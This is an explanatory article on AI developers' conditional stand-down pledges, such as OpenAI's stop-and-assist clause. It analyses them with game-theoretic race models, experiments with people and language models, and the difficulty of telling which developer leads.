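# Conditional Stand-Down Commitments Among Several Near-Equal AI Developers

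## What is a conditional stand-down commitment?

A conditional stand-down commitment, or stand-down pledge for short, is an AI developer's promise to stop or slow its most advanced work once a stated condition holds. In the best-known example, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a rival that was close to succeeding and to help it instead. Such promises respond to the worry that developers, each afraid of coming second, will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. How much a promise can reduce this risk depends on how many developers are in the race and how close together they are. Most work on that question uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

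### The clause in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the heading of long-term safety, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project gets close to AGI first. A stand-down pledge that includes such help is called a stop-and-assist clause.

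OpenAI's commitment covers only "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" rivals, and OpenAI defined neither term. Some restriction makes sense, since few people would want a company to promise to help a reckless developer just because it was ahead. But OpenAI itself decides whether a competitor qualifies, and a company that would rather keep racing can usually find something wrong with a competitor's safety work.

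A pledge's trigger is the condition that brings it into force. OpenAI's trigger is a forecast. It wrote that a typical one might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so it would have to act while AGI was perhaps two years off and might not arrive at all. OpenAI did not say who would make the estimate, and the words "typical" and "might" leave it free to set a different threshold later.

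Promising to stop competing is also different from promising to assist. A company can stop by cancelling its training runs, but to assist a rival it has to hand over something such as staff, computing power or unpublished research. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so two rivals would have to negotiate them late in the race, with a great deal at stake. They would need to settle how long OpenAI stands down, whether it may keep selling its existing products, and what happens if the project it is helping runs into trouble or lets its safety standards slip.

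The clause is less strange for a company than it looks, because elsewhere in the Charter OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. Yet it also commits itself there to staying at the cutting edge, on the ground that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Taken together, OpenAI promised to compete hard up to the trigger and then to stop. (It published new principles in 2026 with a different emphasis, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the Charter was still on its website that August.)

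### Why a follower's withdrawal could make the leader safer

OpenAI explained in the same passage that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The leader in such a race is the developer with the most capable system, and a follower is any developer behind it. A close follower can make the leader less careful, because time the leader spends on precautions gives the follower a chance to overtake it.

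*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put this idea into a small model five years before the Charter. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the other teams.

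Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader, whose safety level is *s*, is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. The second team can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore does better by cutting safety whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader has to keep its own safety at or below that level to win. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader settles at a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster six times in ten.

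If the follower withdraws from a race of two, the leader no longer faces competition and can choose total safety. The leader's payoff rises from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's rises from 0.2 to 0.5 because its rival's AI is now safe rather than dangerous. This gain to both is about the best argument for the clause. But once the leader has slowed down, the follower could re-enter with a safety level just under 0.8, win, and get about 0.8 instead of 0.5. A leader that anticipates this risk will not slow down unless it trusts the follower to stay out.

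The same arithmetic applies to the term "value-aligned". A developer presumably feels little enmity toward a project that shares its aims. When enmity is no larger than the gap, the follower has no reason to rejoin the race, but the leader would have chosen total safety even if the follower had kept competing. In this model, then, the promise is easy to keep only when it isn't needed for safety.

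There is some behavioural evidence that falling behind has the effect OpenAI feared. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged in a laboratory race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Because these were people playing a stylised game, the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a company.

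Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that extra time makes the leader's system safer. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, and they make less progress on safety at every level of capability. The usual reply, which they take seriously, is that safety research needs stronger models, both to study and to use as researchers. If so, a slower leader also learns more slowly, and a follower's withdrawal improves safety less than the added time suggests. They answer that much of the work is social and political, such as passing laws and reaching agreements between states, and that better models do little to speed it up.

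### Pausing alone and pausing together

A developer can promise restraint in other ways. It can pause unilaterally, regardless of what its rivals do, or it can make a conditional pause pledge, which is a promise to slow or stop if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one company with a rule that binds all companies. In its model, each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule, set to serve the companies' joint interest, would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. When only one company adopts the slower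 pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario as illustrations rather than estimates, so the comparison between one company slowing down and all of them doing so is more useful than the figures.

A conditional pause pledge aims at a rule common to all developers. It doesn't designate a leader, so nobody has to decide who is ahead or whose values are good enough, but it has no effect until the others join. Under a stop-and-assist clause, one company can act alone, and one project continues toward AGI with more time and help, but everyone concerned has to know which project that is.

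Some safety promises are not conditional stand-down commitments. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan calculates that the accord would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it would without the accord.

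### Two games

Game theorists describe a situation by its players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, though the outcome can still be bad for every player.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simple race game for the research organisation RAND. The players are two countries, but the arithmetic works equally well for two companies. Each player either holds back or races. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the one that holds back has a smaller chance, *x*, of being first. If either races, both lose *c*, the harm from a possible disaster. The table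 uses *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, with two values of *c*. Developer 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Developer 2 restrains | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 if *c* = 1; 1, 5 if *c* = 3 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 7, 3 if *c* = 1; 5, 1 if *c* = 3 | 5, 5 if *c* = 1; 3, 3 if *c* = 3 |

Suppose *c* = 1. If Developer 2 holds back, Developer 1 gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If Developer 2 races, Developer 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 each, although both would get 6 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that competition could put AI companies in a similar situation, where each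 has too little reason to develop responsibly by itself.

With *c* = 3, a developer that races against a restrained rival gets 5, but it would get 6 by holding back. Against a rival that races, it still does better by racing (3 rather than 1). Each developer's best reply is now to match the other, so the game has two equilibria, and both developers prefer the restrained one. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The switch comes where *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 with these numbers. A smaller prize for coming first has the same effect as a worse disaster, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely partly on this. They doubt that a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, and once they lower the payoff for racing alone to match that of joint restraint, racing is no longer the better choice in every case.

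People disagree about which game the real race resembles, and much of the disagreement is about how they value a disaster. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the philosophy teacher ikaxas (2026) calculates how high the risk of losing control must be before building the system alone is worse than nobody building it. If nobody builds it, everyone gets 0. A lone builder either wins or loses control of the system. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 percent risk; if the two are equal in size, it is 50 percent. A commenter objected that an executive who expects advanced AI to save him from dying of old age may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

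*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result, that a catastrophe striking everyone does not affect the choice between racing and waiting. The same is true in the right-hand column of the table. Against a rival that races, a developer gains 2 by racing too, whether *c* is 1 or 300, because it loses *c* either way. Fear of disaster gives a developer a reason to hold back only if doing so would prevent the disaster, and in this game it would do so only if the rival is already holding back.

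In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does worse by keeping its promise than by breaking it, so the promise needs penalties or something else that changes the payoffs. In an assurance game, it is enough that each developer believes the others will keep theirs.

A stop-and-assist clause leads to an outcome that is not in the table, in which one developer leaves the race and the other continues carefully alone. The leader gets 10 and the follower gets 2, and neither loses anything to a disaster. The follower would get more than 2 from mutual racing, even when *c* is 3. An equal that stands down gives up an even chance of winning, which a distant follower never had, so the "case-by-case agreements" would have to give it a large enough share of the leader's gains to make up for that loss.

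### One leader in the clause, three at the frontier

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at the frontier, and Chinese developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) are some months behind. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google first on the testing company's index on October 28. Three weeks later, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's best model third, behind one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

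OpenAI wrote its clause for a case where one project is close to AGI while OpenAI and the others are still some way off. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now near-equal developers: the gaps between them are small compared with measurement error or a few months' progress. If one of them had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, the other two would probably have much the same chance, so it would be hard to tell which company should stand down, or in whose favour. Even if OpenAI withdrew to give Anthropic more time, Google would still be close behind.

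## What changes when a third developer is close?

A leader can slow down only by as much as its lead over the nearest developer still racing. If one follower withdraws, the next becomes the nearest, so the lead grows only by the gap between those two followers. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 100, 99 and 80 on a common scale. If the second withdraws, the lead grows from 1 to 20. If the third were at 98 instead, the lead would grow only from 1 to 2.

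Armstrong and colleagues derived a rule that converts these leads into risks, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams. Suppose full precautions set a developer back 100 points and enmity is 0.5. With a lead of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.02 and the race ends in disaster 98 times in 100. The second developer's withdrawal lowers this to 60 in 100 if the third is at 80, but only to 96 if the third is at 98. The second developer gives up the same amount in both cases. The leader could choose total safety only if the third withdrew as well, so with near-equal developers almost all of the benefit comes with the last withdrawal.

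### When every follower has to stand down

Suppose a leader's followers are all so close behind that it can slow down only if every one of them stands down. If each follower keeps its pledge with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.8 with one follower, 0.64 with two and 0.51 with three. So even if each pledge looks fairly reliable, there is only about an even chance that all three followers stand down.

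Assuming that followers decide independently is pessimistic. The same event, such as a serious accident, might persuade every follower at once, and if they always decided alike, the chance that all of them keep their promises would stay at 0.8 however many there were. On the other hand, the calculation treats each follower's reliability as fixed, and a follower that doubts the others has less reason to keep its own promise.

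A follower that stands down loses *w* whatever the others do, and gains *G* only if the other *k* − 1 followers stand down too. If it thinks each of them will independently do so with probability *p*, the chance that they all will is *p*^(*k* − 1). Standing down is then worth *p*^(*k* − 1) × *G* − *w*, while staying in the race is worth 0. The follower should therefore stand down if *p*^(*k* − 1) is greater than *w*/*G*, which means that *p* has to be greater than (*w*/*G*)^(1/(*k* − 1)).

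| Followers (*k*) | Chance that all stand down if each does with probability 0.8 | Confidence needed in each other follower if *w* is half of *G* | The same if *w* is a tenth of *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

A single follower's withdrawal is enough on its own, so the follower doesn't need confidence in anyone else. If *G* is greater than *w*, standing down is its best choice and the game has one equilibrium.

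With two or more followers, the followers are in an assurance game with two equilibria. If all the others stand down, a follower gets *G* − *w* by joining them and 0 by staying in, so it is an equilibrium for all of them to stand down. If none of the others stands down, a follower that does so alone loses *w* and gains nothing, so it is also an equilibrium for none of them to stand down.

A worse disaster would make joint withdrawal more valuable and so reduce the confidence a follower needs, as the last column of the table shows for a lower cost. It would not get rid of the bad equilibrium, because a follower that withdraws while the others race still prevents nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds only a remark that its two-player result holds for more players, and here it does. (Two players are the norm in this literature: *Cooperating against Catastrophe*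 (2026), in which firms adjust their speed continuously, also has just two.)

### Waiting for someone else to withdraw

So far the leader has needed every follower to withdraw, so no follower could benefit by leaving the sacrifice to the others. That changes if one withdrawal is enough, which the promise to assist could make possible. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 100, 99 and 98, and a follower that stops gives the leader enough computing power to raise it to 118. The leader is then 20 ahead of the third developer if the second stops, or 19 ahead of the second if the third stops. Either follower's help would be enough, but each would rather the other gave it, because the one that stays in the race keeps its research programme and also gets a safer leader.

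Suppose every follower gains *G* if at least one of them withdraws, and only those that withdraw lose *w*. A follower should now stay in if it expects another to withdraw, and withdraw if it expects that nobody else will. Everyone staying in is no longer an equilibrium. There are several equilibria in which exactly one follower withdraws, but the followers disagree about which is best because each wants another company to withdraw.

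If they can't settle that, they may each leave it partly to chance. In the equilibrium where all withdraw with the same probability, each follower is indifferent between withdrawing and staying in, so *w* equals *G* times the chance that none of the others withdraws. When *w* is half of *G*, each follower stays in with probability 0.5 if there are two, 0.71 if there are three and 0.79 if there are four. These numbers match the table above because the equation is the same. The chance that nobody withdraws rises with the number of followers, from 25 percent with two to 35 percent with three and 40 percent with four.

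A follower that stays in the race may also have a stronger incentive to compete, because it now has one fewer rival and can overtake the leader more easily if the leader slows down. Economists see a similar problem with mergers, which can benefit the firms that stay outside them.

Gan models a race among three companies that each put half of their computing power into capability research. If one company cuts its share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction that would result if all three were bound to the same cut. If that company instead cuts its share to 10 percent, the others reduce theirs only to 46 percent.

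When a third developer is close, the rivals might respond to a small cut by speeding up. In Gan's model, a company that avoids catastrophe keeps a basic value, and one company also wins a prize for commercial leadership. With two companies, the rival always responds to a small cut by slowing down a little. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times the basic value, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

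### More teams, smaller leads

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens, on average, as the number of teams grows. Their model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, the teams are close together and a team can gain more by skipping precautions than through skill. All teams have the same enmity, *e*. The answer depends on what the teams know, and there are three cases.

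In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. The cut also raises the chance of disaster, but only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The two effects balance when *s* is µ/(*e* × *n*). With more teams, each team's precautions are less likely to matter, so each takes fewer.

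In the second case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1. The most capable team always wins, and the more capable it is, the more precautions it takes.

In the third case, every team knows every capability, as in the examples above. Among *n* teams drawn at random, the average gap between the first and the second is µ/(*n* + 1), where µ is the range of capabilities. The gap is a third of the range for two teams and a quarter for three, because adding teams puts more of them in the same range.

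The table gives the probability of disaster when µ and *e* are both 0.5.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 81% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 84% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in the second case when µ is large. Only weak teams skimp on safety there, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. But at that µ, the teams are too far apart to count as near-equal developers.

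Complete ignorance is the safest case, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". This is a problem for a stop-and-assist clause, because a follower can't stand down in the leader's favour without knowing who the leader is. With these numbers, moving from complete ignorance to full knowledge raises the risk in a three-team race from 67 percent to 75 percent. If the second team then withdraws, the risk falls to 50 percent, because the third team is on average twice as far behind the leader as the second was. The size of this drop depends heavily on the gaps between teams, and a typical draw from this range leaves much larger gaps than the 100, 99 and 98 of the first example.

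Gan's model gives a similar pattern for a different reason. When two companies race, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three companies, each puts in 50 percent and the probability is 75 percent. With four or five, each puts in 95 percent, the model's maximum, and the probability is 81 percent. An extra company gives every other company one more rival to take the prize from. It also reduces the share of the total danger that each company counts as its own, from a half to a third to a quarter. For these figures, Gan holds the industry's total danger constant for a given pace of research, so only the incentives change. When each extra company adds its own danger, the companies don't always speed up, but the total risk still rises in all the cases calculated.

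*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide an industry's fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry into more firms shifts more of the pool toward speed. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. If an industry is just above the critical level, one firm's exit could matter much more than the change in the leader's head start suggests.

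They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the risk on one side of the critical number of firms and lowers it on the other. If the same holds for resources that one firm gives to another, keeping the promise to assist by handing computing power to the leader could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many rivals remain.

### When one unsafe team is enough to win

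In the models so far, each developer works out its best reply. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead use evolutionary game theory, in which teams imitate whichever teams do best, and ask which habits spread. In each round of a race, a team either takes precautions, which cost money and hold it to normal speed, or ignores them and moves *s* times as fast. Teams earn a small income each round, and those that finish first share a large prize. A team that never takes precautions has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

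When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Each team has the same share of the prize whether all the teams are safe or none are, but unsafe teams reach it *s* times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. The teams are therefore better off all being safe than all being unsafe if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. If teams move one and a half times as fast without precautions, this threshold is a risk of one in three. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of teams.

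A safe team gets a share of the prize only if all the others are safe too, because a single unsafe team would finish before it. To find whether safety spreads, the method adds up what a safe team and an unsafe team would each earn with every possible number of safe rivals, from none to all, giving each number equal weight. In units of the prize won at normal speed, a safe team's total is 1/*N*, its share when all *N* teams are safe. An unsafe team shares the prize only with other unsafe teams, so its total is (1 − *r*) × *s* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*). Safety spreads when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

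With *s* at 1.5, this threshold is 0.78 for two teams, 0.88 for three, 0.92 for four and 0.94 for five. When the chance of disaster is between one in three and the threshold, the teams would all do better if they were all safe, but they end up unsafe. With five teams, even a 90 percent chance of losing everything isn't enough to make safe behavior spread. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds for short races when a disaster also hurts the other teams.

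Taking precautions in this model is much like standing down in the threshold game, since it benefits a team only if every team does it. One strategy in the model is roughly equivalent to the conditional pause pledge. A team using it starts out safe and stays safe only as long as every team was safe in the previous round. In a short race, this team does no better against unsafe teams than one that is always safe, because by the time it reacts, the unsafe team is half a step ahead and keeps that lead when both move at the same speed.

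That is unusual, because players who cooperate for as long as their partners do are good at sustaining cooperation in most repeated games. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) confirmed for two teams that adding such a player does not make a short race safer. They then let safe teams give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. A sanction strong enough to stop both teams makes safe behavior spread across the whole range of conditions in which it is better for everyone. In several scenarios, rewards also kept teams safe while allowing faster development. These rewards could include sharing knowledge and staff, which is close to what OpenAI promised by "assist", except that in this model the team that helps stays in the race.

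In longer races, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe habits spread much more easily. A pledge triggered by a better-than-even chance of success within two years would take effect in conditions closer to the short race. The assumption that teams imitate each other is weaker, because it suits a large population (the calculations use 100 teams) better than three companies whose executives know each other and can talk.

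### Races played by people and language models

Two studies from the summer of 2026 observed how players behaved in a game based on this race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online completed the game, playing in pairs. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Players also earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

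The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers' planned comparison of the 60 and 90 percent groups found no difference in how often people played unsafe. A test of people's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. People played unsafe more often in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later. At its main setting, however, an evolutionary model of the same game predicts unsafe moves 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. If people playing for small stakes under fixed rules depart that far from the theory, it would be rash to infer a company's behaviour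 directly from an equilibrium.

The other player's last move did predict people's choices. Among players who had just made a safe move, the odds of switching to an unsafe one were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. In the main analysis, being further behind predicted an unsafe move after a round where both played safe, but the result was statistically significant only once the researchers also accounted for each player's first move. Both findings come from unplanned analyses.

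*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same game. In the first five rounds of two-player races, seven models' shares of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). People averaged 56 percent, and they differed from one another much more than most of the models varied from race to race.

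Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, in which each model played against copies of itself. They used two small OpenAI models and ran ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

| Companies | Unsafe moves, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies joined, so the results don't support the prediction that more competitors mean less safety. They are also only weak evidence against it, because there was no matching two-company race and the payoffs changed along with the number of companies. The companies share a fixed income of 4 points per round, and each safe company gives up 1 point for its precautions. When all of them play safe, each company nets 0.33 points a round in a race of three,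 0 in a race of four, and -0.2 in a race of five.

Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, those rates were 63 percent and 50 percent, probably because unsafe moves are faster, so a company that makes many of them tends to take the lead. The executive's description also mattered far more than the number of companies. Changing it from the most cautious to the boldest raised a model's rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

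Models playing this game may not understand it. Pham and colleagues tested the rules on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. In a separate test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Whether the story used to present the game affected the model's play then depended on which letter stood for which move.

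The results from people are more useful for thinking about firms, mainly because they suggest mechanisms to look for. People tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own, and companies plausibly do too. In a race of three, each company has two rivals whose unsafe moves could provoke it. But the human study had only two players per race, so it can't show whether a third makes matters worse. Its players risked only their own winnings, whereas a disaster caused by one AI company could harm its rivals and everyone else. They also couldn't talk, sign an agreement, leave the race or help a competitor. An experiment on stand-down pledges would need at least three players and a way to withdraw, and neither study had both.

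## How can anyone tell who is leading?

A stop-and-assist clause works only if developers agree on who is ahead and on whether that developer deserves help. They could disagree because they care about different capabilities, keep their best models private, rely on imprecise tests, or define "value-aligned" differently.

### Different measures and hidden models

OpenAI's definition of AGI covers many kinds of work, and a developer can be ahead in some and behind in others. Models' ability to do AI research may matter most for a stand-down pledge, because a developer whose models speed up its own research can widen its lead even while a rival sells a better product.

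The ranking of two models can depend on the measure used. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 at predicting text, the task models learn in pretraining, the first stage of training. But GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, against 149 for o3, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Public rankings also leave out models that developers have not released. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three internal models from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders can't reliably infer this kind of progress from computing power either. An Anthropic co-founder said that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company uses, and that most of the Claude models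 it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train.

Because of these hidden models, every developer can believe that it is ahead. Suppose three equal developers each have an internal model three months ahead of its latest public one. Each compares its own internal model with its rivals' public ones and concludes that it leads by three months. A developer can allow for its rivals' hidden models, but it has to guess how good they are. If it guesses that they are two months ahead of the public ones, it still thinks it leads by a month.

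### Small leads and imprecise tests

Even if all developers submitted their best models to the same test, a developer other than the leader could score highest. Suppose each developer's score is its true capability plus an independent, normally distributed random error. Suppose also that the leader's true lead over each rival equals one standard deviation of the error, roughly the size of a typical error.

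Against one rival, both scores contain errors, so the difference between them has a standard deviation 1.41 times as large as that of a single score. The leader then comes out ahead with probability Φ(1/1.41), or 76 percent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Against two equal rivals, it has to outscore both, and the probability falls to 63 percent. (It doesn't fall to 0.76 × 0.76, or 58 percent, because the leader's own error affects both comparisons.)

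| True lead, in standard deviations of the error | Leader scores highest against one rival | Leader scores highest against two equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 48% |
| 1 | 76% | 63% |
| 2 | 92% | 87% |

A lead of about one standard deviation is realistic. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0 (confidence interval 151.5 to 158.4). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released three weeks later, scored 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). Intervals that wide imply a standard deviation of about two points in each score, which is also the gap between the models.

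The typical error in one model's score is about two points, which is about six weeks of progress at the frontier's long-run pace of 16.6 points a year. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* takes that pace from Epoch.

The faster AI progresses, the less time a given capability gap represents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer whose models can handle tasks 10 percent longer than a rival's leads by 3.6 × log₂(1.1) months, or about two weeks. A 50 percent advantage is a lead of about two months. The imaginary three-month lead in the earlier example would look like a 78 percent advantage, so a developer that compared its internal model with public ones might easily feel sure it was ahead.

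### When several developers meet the trigger

OpenAI's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If success means reaching AGI, three developers with a 60 percent chance each would all meet that condition. If it means reaching AGI first, their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent, so at most one developer can meet it. Three equal developers would each have at most a one-in-three chance, so none of them would meet it.

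The requirement that the rival get close to AGI first doesn't help much. If a rival is two weeks ahead and both companies progress at the same rate, the rival reaches the threshold two weeks before OpenAI. Forecasts of AGI can differ by years, so nobody could identify those two weeks with any confidence.

Suppose three developers had all adopted OpenAI's clause and trusted one another's values. Each independently measures all three, continues if it finds itself ahead, and otherwise stops and assists whichever developer it thinks is ahead. If the true leader is one standard deviation ahead of two equal rivals, each developer identifies it correctly 63 percent of the time. The outcomes then have the following probabilities.

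| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two developers stop and assist the one that continues | 27% |
| One continues, but at least one of the others assists a developer that has also stopped | 27% |
| Two or three continue | 22% |
| All three stop | 24% |

The clause works as intended only about a quarter of the time. In about another quarter of cases, it fails because, for example, A assists B while B assists C, and A's help is useful only if B passes it on. When all three stop, the result resembles a joint pause, except that each developer expected another to continue. Once they discover the mistake, each has a reason to restart, and by then a fourth developer has had time to catch up.

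These figures assume that developers measure themselves as impartially as they measure their rivals. If each developer also counts its own internal models, which its rivals can't see, more of them will continue, and in the example with the three-month gap, all three will.

If the three relied on one shared test, they would always back the same developer, although it would be the wrong one 37 percent of the time. That would still be an improvement, because when developers are nearly equal and equally careful, which one continues matters much less than whether the other two stop and help it. But each follower would give up roughly a one-in-three chance of winning because of a score that may be mostly noise.

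### OpenAI's perplexity record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's own results as a start.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), explains how to calculate it. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

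overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. At 0.91, a model gives the correct token a probability of about 40 percent on (geometric) average. At 0.76, where OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, the probability is 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which is about 50 percent.

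Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A developer needs to know only its own score to obey such a limit, so nobody has to identify a leader. Such limits therefore suit a conditional pause pledge better than a stop-and-assist clause.

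Both kinds of pledge need scores that are comparable across companies, and perplexity scores aren't yet. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log-probabilities that add up to 90 for each. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.72. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct it.

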